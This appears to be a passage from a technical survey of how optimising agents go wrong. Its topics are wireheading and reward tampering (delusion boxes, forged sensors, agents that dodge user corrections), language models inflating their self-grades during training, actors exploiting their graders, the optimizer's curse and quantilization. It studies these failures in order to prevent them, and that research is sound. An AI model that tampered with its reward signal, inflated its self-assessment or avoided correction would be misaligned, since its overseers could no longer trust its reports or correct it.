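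A self-model also helps an agent with limited computing power decide whether to get more. The agent can learn from experience how much earlier improvements helped, though it can't calculate what it would conclude with a faster processor without having one. Hibbard compares this with chess programs, whose playing strength rises predictably with search depth, so a programmer can estimate an improved program's strength before building it.

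Hibbard does not prove that a self-modelling agent will keep its design. His proof covers a simpler self-modifying agent and assumes that it has enough computing power to calculate every value exactly and that the environment can affect it only through its observations. A self-modelling agent has to approximate these values, and its surroundings can directly alter its memory and circuits. Hibbard recommends giving the agent no action that directly edits its core program. The agent could still build another machine to do the editing, so he relies mainly on removing the motive.

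He also wants the program to detect and correct errors, and to check that new hardware will compute correctly before using it. If the agent uses an unreliable processor and gets poor results, it should learn from the low values in its history to avoid such processors. This works for faults that lead to low scores. But if a fault in the evaluator raises the score of a bad result, the history will record a success, and the self-model will learn to repeat whatever action came before it.

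## Reward signals and sensors the agent can alter

A fault in the evaluator can raise an agent's score by accident, but an agent that can reach its own sensors, wiring or memory may be able to raise it on purpose. *Wireheading* means obtaining high reward or utility readings by altering the channel or mechanism that produces them. The name comes from experiments that Olds and Milner published in 1954, in which rats pressed a button to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains through an electrode. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) reports that the rats forgot to eat and sleep.

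### What the agent can alter

Everitt and colleagues use the term *reward tampering* for an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward. This process includes a program that computes the reward, sensors that supply the program's input and, often, a way for the user to correct the program. In *reward function tampering*, the agent changes the program, its output, or the feedback that trains it. In *input tampering*, the agent doesn't change the program but gives it false information. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have reached its destination, and stop driving.

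*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) divides wireheading more finely, into six forms. One of its examples is a cleaning robot that gets more reward when it observes less dirt.

| What the robot alters | What it might do |
|---|---|
| Reward signal | Overwrite the memory cell that holds its latest reward |
| Reward function | Edit the program so that every room earns the highest reward |
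| Observation | Replace the camera's image with a picture of a clean room |
| Observation function | Change the camera so that every room produces that picture |
| Belief | Write "the room is clean" into the memory that stores its beliefs |
| Belief update function | Edit its reasoning so that any evidence makes it believe the room is clean |

Only some of these changes can increase a given robot's reward. If the reward depended directly on the true state of the room, a false image or belief would not increase it. If the reward depends on the camera image, the robot can increase it by forging the image, and if it depends on the robot's beliefs, by forging a belief.

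Majha and colleagues tested the first four forms in a simulator that runs an approximation of AIXI on small grids, 7 to 20 tiles wide. The agent normally earns reward by finding a tile that dispenses it, but each grid also contains a blue tile that alters the agent. In one version, stepping on the blue tile replaces every later reward with a number of about 9 × 10¹⁵. Agents that planned only a few steps ahead sometimes missed the blue tile, while those that planned far enough ahead used it consistently. The experimenters had put the means of tampering on the grid, so the tests provide little evidence about how hard it would be for an agent to find a way to tamper on its own.

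Everitt and colleagues describe a similar grid containing rocks and diamonds. The user wants the agent to bring diamonds to a goal area and keep rocks out, so the intended reward is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. The actual reward depends on two settings, one for diamonds and one for rocks, each either +1 or −1. The settings initially reward rocks by mistake. The agent can visit the user, who corrects them, or change them itself by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent sets both to +1 and collects everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it gets a reward of 3, although the intended reward is −1.

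One remedy is to make the agent judge future states by its current reward function, as the realistic agent does. It then has no reason to set both values to +1, but if it foresees that the user will correct its settings, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that plans as if its current reward function will always control its actions. This agent neither avoids the user nor changes the settings, and it gathers diamonds once the user has corrected it. Like the ignorant agent, it fails to anticipate changes to itself. That failure made the ignorant agent careless about damage, but here it lets the user correct a mistake, though the agent also has no motive to protect its reward function from accidents.

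### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what ideal agents would do if they could control everything they observed. They gave variants of AIXI a *delusion box*, a device that sits between the agent and the rest of the world. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program $d_t$ for the box. The world produces an observation $o^e_t$, and the agent receives

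$$o_t=d_t(o^e_t).$$

At first the box passes every observation through unchanged. Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ in their utility functions and in how much they weight later steps.

The *reinforcement-learning agent* receives its reward as part of its observation, so it programs the box to return the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It does this once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let $P$ be its probability that there is a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, even if a world without a box would always give full reward. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

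$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If it expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work, this threshold is two thirds.

The *goal-seeking agent* gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, but each step of delay halves the value. Suppose reaching the goal takes ten steps, while the shortest sequence of observations that would satisfy the utility function takes three. Forging that sequence is better if the agent assigns a probability above 1/128 to the box being able to produce it.

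The *prediction-seeking agent* gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. An ideal predictor makes roughly $-\log_2\rho$ mistakes while learning an environment to which it initially gave probability $\rho$. Suppose the agent initially gave its actual environment a probability of $2^{-1000}$ and environments with a delusion box a combined probability of $2^{-20}$. It would make about 1,000 mistakes while learning the whole environment, but only about 20 before becoming confident that it has a box. It can then program the box to return an endless string of zeros, which it will always predict correctly.

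The *knowledge-seeking agent* tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can by some distant step. Its utility is the negative of the total initial probability of all environments that still fit its history. If it uses the box to feed itself a string of zeros, that string fits every environment with a box, so with the same numbers the total cannot fall below $2^{-20}$. Real observations could bring it down towards $2^{-1000}$. The agent therefore avoids constant use of the box, which would hide the information it seeks.

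The knowledge-seeking agent is unharmed because it can't learn anything from a message it has written to itself. But it values only information about the world, so its utility function would be a poor choice for someone who wanted tomatoes. Ring and Orseau support their results with arguments that are less rigorous than proofs. Their argument about this agent assumes that it already knows its environment, though they expect an agent that is still learning to behave similarly.

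They then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. Once the reinforcement-learning agent has guaranteed itself full reward, the main thing it can lose is the program that keeps the box running. Under some simplifying assumptions, its best behaviour is identical to that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code. The reinforcement-learning agent can forge its reward and still receive accurate information about threats. The goal-seeking agent has to replace its observations, so it may first make itself safe, for instance by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. An agent that has wireheaded may therefore still act on the outside world.

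### Which part is at fault?

The reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box has a flawed objective. Its specification S is the sum of the rewards it receives, including forged ones. H adds up the rewards correctly, and the search finds the plan with the highest total. The designers wanted something else, so the disagreement is between S and D. Ring and Orseau similarly describe the agent as "just doing its job" from its own perspective. A proof that the box raises expected reward would be correct, so, as they note, being a Gödel machine would not stop the agent from using the box.

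A good test of this verdict is to change only the utility function. Suppose the greenhouse computer can either grow 38 kilos of saleable tomatoes, or grow nothing and hang a weight on the scale so that it reads 500. If the computer maximises the reading, it compares 38 with 500 and hangs the weight. With the same beliefs, search and hardware, but a utility function that scores the predicted harvest, it compares 38 with 0 and grows tomatoes.

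The post *Response to: Universal agents and utility functions* makes this change to AIXI by replacing the sum of rewards in its formula with a function $U(q,a_1\dots a_m)$, which can depend on what happens inside the environment program $q$, not just on the rewards $q$ outputs. According to the post, this removes any danger of wireheading. But somebody still has to write a $U$ that can recognise a tomato in any program that might describe the world.

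Hibbard's *model-based utility functions*, proposed in 2012, are a more practical version of the idea. The agent learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and its utility function scores the states of the modelled environment. If the model includes the delusion box, the agent can predict that using it will change its observations without improving the world. In a 2013 note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard argued that the box naturally extends the idea of wireheading to agents that have no reward signal. On that view, his model-based agents would avoid wireheading by rejecting the box, although Everitt and colleagues point out that he showed this only in specific cases.

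A model-based agent could still have a motive to falsify its beliefs if its utility function scored the beliefs it will hold in the future. It has no such motive if it uses its present model to predict the world and scores that prediction. For example, a cleaning robot using its present model would predict that if it edited itself to believe a dirty room was clean, the room would still be dirty.

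Everitt and colleagues also point out that the utility function must interpret the model correctly. One model might store 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A utility function written for the first model would then prefer the wrong state, although nothing outside the agent had changed. The fault would lie in how the agent's parts were connected, not in the objective.

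### Learning the utility function from evidence

Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that an agent could be uncertain about its utility function and learn about it from experience. The agent has a probability distribution over possible utility functions and updates it as its history grows. It values an action $a$ by

$$\sum_h P(h\mid a)\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h),$$

where $h$ is a possible future history and $U$ a possible utility function. The post *Value learners & wireheading* uses the example of a drone that can take a sandwich to your workplace or your home. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that you want it at work. It can go there immediately for an expected utility of 0.7, or check your calendar first and get close to 1.

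If the drone can edit the calendar, the result depends on $P(U\mid h)$, the probability it assigns to each utility function $U$ given its history $h$. The drone gains nothing by writing an entry if it knows that its own entry is no evidence of where you want the sandwich. But if it treats that entry as honest evidence, it can choose whichever utility function is easiest to satisfy.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, show how this happens when the evidence is a reward. In their model, a person with the true utility function $u^*$ sees the state of the world and gives an honest reward. The agent receives this reward only after it has passed through a channel that the agent may have altered. The value of an action is

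$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{r}B(r\mid s)\sum_{u}C(u\mid s,r)\,u(s).$$

$B$ gives the agent's predictions of the next state $s$ and the received reward $r$, and $C$ gives its beliefs about which utility function $u$ is true. Without further restrictions, this agent is no better than an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, because the formula reduces to the expected received reward.

They illustrate this with a chess agent that can reach a neutral position or lose. The agent considers two utility functions. Both assign 0 to the neutral position, but the true one assigns −1 to a loss and the other assigns +1. The agent initially gives the true function a probability of 2/3. Under its formula, if it loses and alters its sensor to report a reward of 1, the report counts as proof that losing is good. Losing then has a value of 1 and the neutral position 0, so the agent loses on purpose.

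Everitt and Hutter prevent this by allowing only *consistency-preserving* actions. For every state an action might lead to, the agent's prediction of the reward it will receive must match the prediction implied by its beliefs about the true utility function. For the sabotaged loss, $B$ assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, but $C$ assigns it only 1/3, so the rule forbids the action. An honest loss is allowed, but its value is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent chooses the neutral position.

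They prove that, for any allowed action, the value reduces to

$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{u}C(u)\,u(s).$$

The received reward is no longer in the formula, so the agent can't raise the value by forging the reward. The agent can still learn from rewards it receives. In an example from Everitt and Hutter, deciding to look in a fridge shouldn't tell you whether there is milk inside, but seeing milk there should. Forging evidence is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

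They also tested the rule in a toy model with 20 states, seven reward levels and ten possible utility functions. The ordinary agent always chose a state that falsified its reward to the maximum of 3. The restricted agent chose only consistency-preserving actions, which under most settings excluded every false signal. The rule still allows some tampering with the sensor. In the neutral chess position, where both utility functions predict a reward of 0, the agent could fix the sensor at 0. The proof covers only a single action and a single reward, and it requires the designers to give the agent two sets of beliefs that agree whenever nobody has altered the signal.

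If the chess agent that loses on purpose is specified to maximise the true utility function, its objective is correct. It fails because it treats a report it forged as honest evidence, which is a pursuit failure. When the ordinary reinforcement-learning agent behaves the same way, the cause is a flawed objective, so seeing an agent alter its reward sensor isn't enough to tell which flaw it has.

### The easy and hard problems of wireheading

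Demski distinguishes an *easy problem* of wireheading from a *hard problem*. The easy problem arises when the designers can write a program that evaluates outcomes, but the agent maximises the program's future output. The solution is for the agent to evaluate every possible future with the present program, including futures in which it has changed that program, as the realistic agent does with its utility function.

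Demski compares this to the difference between using a word and mentioning it. One agent maximises whatever function the utility module comes to contain, and the other maximises the function it contains now. The easy problem is therefore a flawed objective with a known repair, at least when the designers have a suitable function.

The hard problem arises when the agent cannot directly use the standard it is meant to meet. If it aims to satisfy a person, for example, it may be able to make the person easier to satisfy. Using its present evaluation program doesn't prevent this, because the standard is in the person's head.

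Everitt and colleagues describe two approaches to this problem. In the first, the agent treats the user's feedback as evidence about a fixed utility function that it can't influence. This works only if the agent correctly understands how feedback relates to the user's wishes, including feedback it has interfered with. In the second, the agent maximises the reward function the user would have ended up with if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. This removes a direct reason to manipulate the user, but the agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under that policy. Under either approach, an agent might still want more information badly enough to interrogate the user by force.

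Demski also gives an example in which there is no sensor or wire to alter. Suppose an AI is meant to do what an ideal human society would decide after careful deliberation. It can't simulate the society, so it has to reason about what the society would conclude. The society might build a simulation of the real world that contains a copy of the AI. If the copy could escape and take over the deliberation, the AI might expect the society to choose values that are easy to satisfy. Demski tentatively suggests that the AI should ignore any influence its choices have on its estimate of its utility function.

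Some critics think that much of this literature misunderstands reinforcement learning. Rewards strengthen whatever computations led to them, so a trained system need not have reward as its goal. An agent that came to care about diamonds before it understood its training might not want to alter its reward. Demski agrees that reinforcement learners don't by definition seek control of their reward. But he worries that training can't penalise a system for modelling the reward channel accurately, because such a system will predict the rewards at least as well as any other. The critics reply that training doesn't select systems for predicting rewards. AIXI's specification makes reward its goal, but to diagnose why a trained system wireheads, somebody first has to show what goal its training produced.

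### Language models that grade their own work

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) tested a simple case in which a model could influence its reward. Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. An external measure scored the answers, and for summaries it used overlap with a reference text. Each run had 500 rounds. Training made outputs more likely when they earned more reward than the recent average.

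The experiment had three conditions. In *Control*, the reward was the external score. In *Honest*, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In *Selfgrade*, the grade was the reward.

On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, while its external score was about 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average self-grade minus the average external score, reached about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition. It was about 0.55 in the Honest condition, where inflating a grade earned no reward. More than half of the inflation therefore looks like ordinary overconfidence, and the remaining 0.37 or so is attributable to the reward.

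Inflation was much lower for film reviews, at about 0.20 in the Selfgrade condition. Mistral inflated its grades for arithmetic while still getting about 75% of the answers right, so a model can learn to inflate its grades and still learn the task.

Africa and Ting also prove that tampering is optimal if it is always available and always yields a reward of 1, while honest work yields at most $r<1$. One step of honest work then yields at least $1-r$ less than tampering, regardless of the discount factor. The self-grading condition nearly meets these assumptions by design, because the model can give itself a high grade.

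Training could raise the grades simply by making high numbers more likely, so the models did not have to discover a sensor, plan an attack on it, or recognize that the grade was their reward. The result is good evidence that this training set-up rewards inflated grades, but only weak evidence about whether a language model would seek control of its reward. Africa and Ting acknowledge that larger models may behave differently, and that a model aware of its situation might inflate its grades to influence its deployment even if the grades did not affect its reward.

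They argue that most reward hacking calls for a better specification of the reward, but that wireheading calls for a system in which the agent can't control the reward signal. Their experiment doesn't separate these remedies, because switching from Selfgrade to Honest both removes the model's control over the reward and replaces a bad reward definition, "the grade you give yourself", with a better one.

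### What the designers meant

In *Defining AI wireheading*, Stuart Armstrong argues that nobody can identify wireheading without knowing what the designers wanted. On his definition, an AI wireheads when it is supposed to optimise some property of the world and instead takes control of the system that measures that property. If two AIs compete for the highest score in a game and their designers don't care how they get it, an AI that alters the score is following a correct objective.

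Boing Boing's *Wireheading* (2020) reprints a series of Armstrong's examples about an AI that is supposed to raise air pressure. He thinks the AI is clearly wireheading if it alters the wire to its reward counter, threatens the people who control the wire, makes every barometer show high pressure, or builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air. He doesn't consider it a central example of wireheading if the AI fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, although this is still an alignment failure.

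The barometers in the domes correctly measure the high pressure around them, but that is no longer the pressure of the atmosphere. Armstrong's definition handles this by requiring the measuring system to be much smaller than the property it is meant to measure. A few domes are tiny compared with the atmosphere, whereas the carbon dioxide changes the atmosphere itself. The definition has no sharp boundary, since the AI could build larger and larger domes.

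Everitt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their formal model. They say an agent tampers with its reward function when it breaks a condition under which the designers expected the function to match their intentions. A description of the states, actions and rewards does not include those conditions, so no one can tell from it whether tampering has occurred. Kripke likewise argued that physical facts alone do not determine what counts as a malfunction.

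Armstrong concludes that every case of wireheading is a failure of value alignment, because some goal of the designers goes unmet. That doesn't mean the specification is flawed in every case. If S is "maximise the barometer readings", building the domes satisfies S, and the objective is flawed. If S is "maximise the pressure of the atmosphere" but the planner compares barometer readings instead, building the domes violates S, and the implementation is flawed. An engineer has to find out what the designers specified before she can tell which is flawed.

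Majha and colleagues conjecture that all misalignment is either wireheading or *specification gaming*, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the design of its reward function. Their example of gaming is an AI that circled one spot in a boat race to collect points and never finished. The categories overlap, however. Everitt and colleagues classify input tampering as a kind of gaming, because a false input makes the reward function return the wrong reward.

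The conjecture is more plausible if it covers only misalignment, which Majha and colleagues define as a conflict between the agent's goals and the designers'. That excludes the greenhouse computer that wrongly predicts 45 saleable kilos, because its goal is right. As an account of all wrong optima, the conjecture is false. The wrong prediction involves neither tampering nor a badly designed reward, and neither does a plan whose description happens to trigger a hardware fault. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) lists distributional shift, a change between the conditions an agent learned from and those it meets later, alongside wireheading and misspecified rewards. An agent can fail after such a change even if its reward function is right and it has never altered a sensor.

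## Plans that exploit errors in the agent's own judgement

An agent with sound hardware and accurate sensors can still settle on a wrong optimum, because it has to predict the results of its plans and can get them wrong. The greenhouse computer misjudged a single plan when it expected 45 saleable kilos from heavy watering. An agent that compares thousands of plans makes thousands of such errors, and it tends to choose plans it has overestimated.

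Suppose the computer compares 1,000 watering schedules, each of which would yield 38 kilos. Its predictions are right on average, but their errors have a standard deviation of 2 kilos. The computer chooses the schedule with the highest prediction, which will be about 44.5 kilos on average, but it still harvests only 38 kilos.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and proved that it is general. A decision maker has $n$ alternatives with true values $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_n$, meaning the values that an unlimited analysis would find. A limited analysis gives the estimates $V_1,\dots,V_n$. The estimates are unbiased, so the error for any particular alternative averages zero. If $i^*$ is the alternative with the highest estimate, then

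$$E[V_{i^*}-\mu_{i^*}]\ge 0.$$

The proof, as Ben-Haim (2019) gives it in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, takes one line. Let $b$ be the alternative that is truly best. Then

$$V_{i^*}-\mu_{i^*}\;\ge\;V_{i^*}-\mu_b\;\ge\;V_b-\mu_b.$$

The first step holds because no true value is higher than $\mu_b$, and the second because no estimate is higher than $V_{i^*}$. The last term averages zero because which alternative is truly best doesn't depend on the estimates, so the first term must average zero or more.

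The effect grows with the number of alternatives. If $n$ estimates are independent and each is at most $v$ with probability $F(v)$, the highest is at most $v$ with probability $F(v)^n$. When the true values are equal and the errors are normally distributed, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations for three alternatives, 1.54 for ten, about 3.2 for 1,000 and about 4.9 for a million.

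These figures assume that the alternatives are equally good and their errors unrelated. When one alternative is better than the rest, it is often chosen because it is better, and its own estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler tried three alternatives whose true values were one standard deviation apart, and at first reported an average overestimate of 0.22. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) raised this to 0.54, although the best alternative is still chosen 73% of the time. Shared errors also weaken the curse. If the greenhouse computer overestimates next month's sunshine, it overrates every schedule, and the ranking may hardly change.

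An overrated plan can still be as good as any other. When all 1,000 schedules yield 38 kilos, the computer loses nothing by choosing the one it overrates most. The optimizer's curse does more damage when the agent judges some plans less accurately than others. In an example from the comments on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, one box holds 50 gold coins and has an accurate label. Nine others hold 45 coins each, but each label is off by the difference between the rolls of two 20-sided dice. Those nine labels ranged from 36 to 60, so someone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50.

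Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior belief. If true values are normally distributed around $m$ with standard deviation $\tau$, and an estimate's error has standard deviation $\sigma$, the best guess at the true value is

$$m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(V-m).$$

Suppose the person knows from experience that boxes hold about 45 coins, with a standard deviation of 5. The dice give the labels an error of about 8, so the best guess for the box labelled 60 is about 49 coins. The best guess for the box with the accurate label is still 50, so that box is the better choice. When every estimate has the same error and the same prior, the correction lowers the expectations but doesn't change the ranking.

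Choosing by the corrected values produces no disappointment on average if the beliefs used in the formula are right. Ben-Haim asks where the decision maker is supposed to get those beliefs. For an agent, the question is whether it knows how wrong its own predictions can be, which matters most when very large errors are possible.

### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values, though rare, are much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose errors average zero, but the chance of a large upward error falls only with the cube of its size, so that an error twice as large is about eight times as rare. (This is a Pareto distribution shifted to have a mean of zero.) For plans of equal true value, the average overestimate of the winner in standard deviations is then:

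| Plans compared | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 14 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 155 |

The two columns are almost the same with ten plans, so a small trial would give little warning of what happens in a large search.

Heavy-tailed errors also reduce the true value of the plan the agent chooses. Suppose the plans' true values and the agent's errors each have a standard deviation of 1, and the true values are normally distributed. If the errors are normal too, the plan the agent rates highest among 1,000 is about 2.3 better than an average plan, and the one it rates highest among a million is about 3.4 better. Half of the chosen plan's apparent advantage is real, and searching more plans leads to better choices.

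If the errors have the heavy-tailed distribution, the plan ranked first among 1,000 is only about 0.3 better than average, and the plan ranked first among a million is about 0.03 better. The top plan nearly always ranks first because of a huge error, and is otherwise quite ordinary. This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops tracking the goal under strong optimisation.

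A Bayesian agent that knew about the heavy tail would distrust a score of 155, but one that wrongly assumed normal errors would use the formula to halve the score and expect a true value of about 77.

### The score of a plan and the value of its outcome

In these calculations the search runs into errors by chance. In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued that a common agent design gives the agent a motive to look for errors. In this design, an *actor* proposes plans and a *grader* scores them, for instance by estimating how many diamonds each plan would produce. The designers want diamonds, so they train the actor to find the plans with the highest grades.

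Turner illustrates the problem with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version, the son cares about working hard. In the other, he cares about how highly his mother would rate his plans, which he judges with a mental model of her. At first both sons study. Then the second son finds that his model gives slightly higher ratings to plans that keep him near the gym teacher, on whom his mother has a crush. When he becomes far more intelligent, he studies the model and discovers that it gives ten million to a plan of making some meaningless chalk marks and tilting his head, while a good day's work gets an 8 or a 9. The first son has no reason to look for such a plan, because it involves no work.

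The argument depends on a distinction between the score $g(p)$ an evaluator gives a plan $p$ and the value $u(o)$ of the plan's outcome $o$. An agent that wants a valuable outcome uses $g(p)$ as an estimate of $u(o)$ and is worse off for any error in it. An agent that wants a high score benefits from an upward error as much as from a good plan. Both agents may contain the same evaluator. Turner says that a person who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun isn't maximising a grade. He would be if his only aim were to find the plan he would rate as most fun.

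This differs from wireheading because the actor doesn't have to alter anything. It can happen even when the grader is a fixed function inside the agent that nobody tampers with, as long as the grader misjudges some possible plan. Demski's solution to the easy problem of wireheading is to judge every future by the present evaluation program. That doesn't help here, because the second son already judges all his plans by his present model of his mother.

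As with the barometers, the diagnosis depends on what the designers specified. The objective is flawed if they wrote down "maximise the grade", but if they specified diamonds, the agent has a pursuit failure.

Turner doubts that designers can solve the problem by building a better grader. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of 20 steps has $10^{20}$ possible plans, and the grader must avoid badly overrating any of them. Turner thinks that checking a plan stops being easier than inventing one when the inventor can study the checker and is trying to fool it. He also observes that a grader for diamonds seems about as hard to make foolproof as a grader for human values, and takes this as a sign that the difficulty comes from the design rather than the goal.

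Turner expects an agent that holds the value itself to avoid plans that exploit errors in its own judgement. It can consider what a plan would lead to, and also what would follow from choosing plans by a particular method. In the heavy-tailed example, an agent that wanted real value and understood its own errors would see that taking the best-looking of a million plans is worth 0.03, while taking the best-looking of 1,000 is worth 0.3. It would search less, or check the winner independently. Turner accepts that such an agent can still make mistakes and that other people can still deceive it, but it isn't trying to deceive itself.

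### Objections to Turner's argument

Turner's critics mostly agree that searching widely for highly graded plans is dangerous, but they doubt that giving the agent the right values avoids the danger.

Some point out that the agent decides what counts as being fooled. An agent trained to value diamonds will value diamonds as it understands them. If its training also rewarded it for making pretty, transparent stones, it might come to value those and fill the world with clear quartz. The designers would say it had exploited an error. By its own standard, the agent would have found an efficient way to get what it values, so its wish to avoid being fooled would not stop it. The conflict remains, but it is between the agent and its designers rather than between two parts of the agent.

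Turner answers that the agent's values don't have to be perfect, because the agent isn't searching for the places where its values differ from the designers'. A defender of his view adds that the grader design needs both an actor that pursues grades and a grader that the actor can't fool, while the other design only needs an agent with the right values. Critics reply that two small errors may be better than one large one. Turner's remedy removes a failure in how the agent pursues its objective, but training may still have given it the wrong objective.

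Another objection is that strong selection causes trouble wherever it happens. Turner thinks that realistic agents will plan much as people plan a trip to the shops, by considering two or three options. But learning and habit have already rejected many others, and if that process favoured slightly the wrong thing, the remaining plans will reflect that error. An agent as capable as a whole society might also need to consider as many ideas as a society does, and people with ordinary human values regularly talk themselves into cults and destructive ideologies. Turner replies that somebody else was usually trying to persuade them, though he concedes that the example made him think dangerous ideas are more common than he had assumed.

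This objection shows that selection can be strong even when the list of plans is short, but not that all selection is equally risky. Selecting plans by their real outcomes, as a gardener does when dropping a schedule after a poor harvest, would tend to eliminate plans that only looked good in prediction. Errors in judging those outcomes would remain.

A third difficulty is that an agent needs a standard by which to improve its own evaluator. In one proposal, the agent is committed to an ideal utility function that its evaluator only approximates. The evaluator could then give a low score to the plan "search as widely as possible and do whatever I rate highest". Critics object that people can't write down their own ideal utility function, and that people corrected their judgement long before anyone suggested they had one. Another proposal is to compare the agent's judgement before an action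 with its judgement afterwards, as when someone expects to enjoy coffee and then tastes it.

The second proposal works well for the greenhouse computer, which can weigh the tomatoes and correct its predictions. It fails for a plan that leaves nobody to judge the result, or that changes the judge. It also can't correct an error that affects both judgements in the same way.

### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting how strongly the agent selects for a high score, a remedy that doesn't require better values or a better evaluator. In her example, given in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an agent without such a limit maximises its winnings on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

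A *quantilizer* starts from a *base distribution*, which gives each action a probability $b(a)$ and might describe what competent people do in the same situation. The designers also choose a fraction $q$. The quantilizer keeps the top-scoring fraction $q of the base distribution and picks from it at random, with the same relative probabilities as before. For example, a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%. With $q=1$, a quantilizer imitates the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches zero, it approaches a maximiser restricted to actions that have nonzero probability in the base distribution.

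Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's main results. Because the quantilizer spreads its choice over a fraction $q$ of the base distribution, it can make any action at most $1/q$ times as likely as before:

$$Q_q(a)\le\frac{b(a)}{q}.$$

Let $c(a)\ge 0$ be the hidden cost of an action, the amount by which its score overstates its real value, and let $k$ be the average hidden cost under the base distribution. Then the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is

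$$\sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\sum_a\frac{b(a)}{q}\,c(a)\;=\;\frac{k}{q}.$$

Suppose one in a million of the schedules that gardeners use would ruin the greenhouse, a loss equivalent to 10,000 kilos of tomatoes, and the others cause no hidden loss. The average hidden loss $k$ is then 0.01 kilos. If the computer's evaluator mistakenly gives the ruinous schedule the highest score, a maximiser that considers every schedule will certainly choose it. A 0.01-quantilizer chooses it with probability at most one in 10,000, so its expected hidden loss is at most 1 kilo.

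The bound holds even if nobody knows which schedule is ruinous or why the evaluator overrates it. It is the same for a mistaken prediction, a coding error or a badly written objective, so designers can use a quantilizer before they know which of these they face. Taylor also proved that if hidden losses can be arbitrarily large, no other strategy has a better worst case than the best quantilizer. If a strategy takes even one action that has zero probability under the base distribution, its possible loss is unlimited, because the base distribution provides no evidence about that action.

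The price is that the quantilizer gives up most of the benefit of a large search. If scores are normally distributed across the base distribution, the trade-off looks like this:

| Fraction $q$ | Average score, in standard deviations above the base average | Largest possible increase in expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 10 times |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 100 times |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1,000 times |

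Each further step adds less to the score and multiplies the bound on the cost by ten. A maximiser choosing among a million actions would get a score of about 4.9, although some of that may be error. A quantilizer is also unlikely to choose actions that are very rare in its base distribution. If one research plan in a billion would cure a disease, a 0.01-quantilizer has at most a one in ten million chance of choosing it.

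### Where the guarantee fails

The bound is only as good as the base distribution. Turner asks what distribution would be both safe and useful, and notes that a random choice among all possible plans would be neither. Human behaviour is a more promising base, but the bound then holds only if the agent can reproduce that behaviour accurately.

Small risks also add up when the agent acts repeatedly. If the greenhouse computer made 10,000 choices, each with a one in 10,000 chance of ruin, it would have about a 63% chance of ruining the greenhouse at some point. Choosing the steps of a single plan one at a time is worse, because a 0.01-quantilizer can make each step up to 100 times as likely, and so a harmful two-step sequence up to 10,000 times as likely. Designers can avoid this by applying the quantilizer once to whole policies, but they then need a base distribution over policies.

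Carey shows that the guarantee also depends on the score erring mainly in one direction. Suppose the score overstates the value of each action in the top-scoring half by 1,000 and understates the value of each action in the other half by 1,000. These errors average to zero over the base distribution, but a 0.5-quantilizer always picks an action worth 1,000 less than its score. If there is no limit to how much the score can understate an action's value, the quantilizer has no guarantee. Imitation keeps its guarantee because it takes good and bad actions in their original proportions. If the score can understate value without limit but can overstate it only by a limited amount, either imitation or full optimisation gives the best guarantee. *When to use quantilization* argues that quantilizing beats imitation when some fairly common actions are much better than the average one, and that otherwise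 imitation is usually best.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a score that only roughly matched the true aim. In the first, a car had to get out of a valley, but its score was how far right it had moved. In the second, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but its score was how far it leaned. The third was a pinball game in which players could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. The quantilizers learned from recordings of people playing, with 901 for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball.

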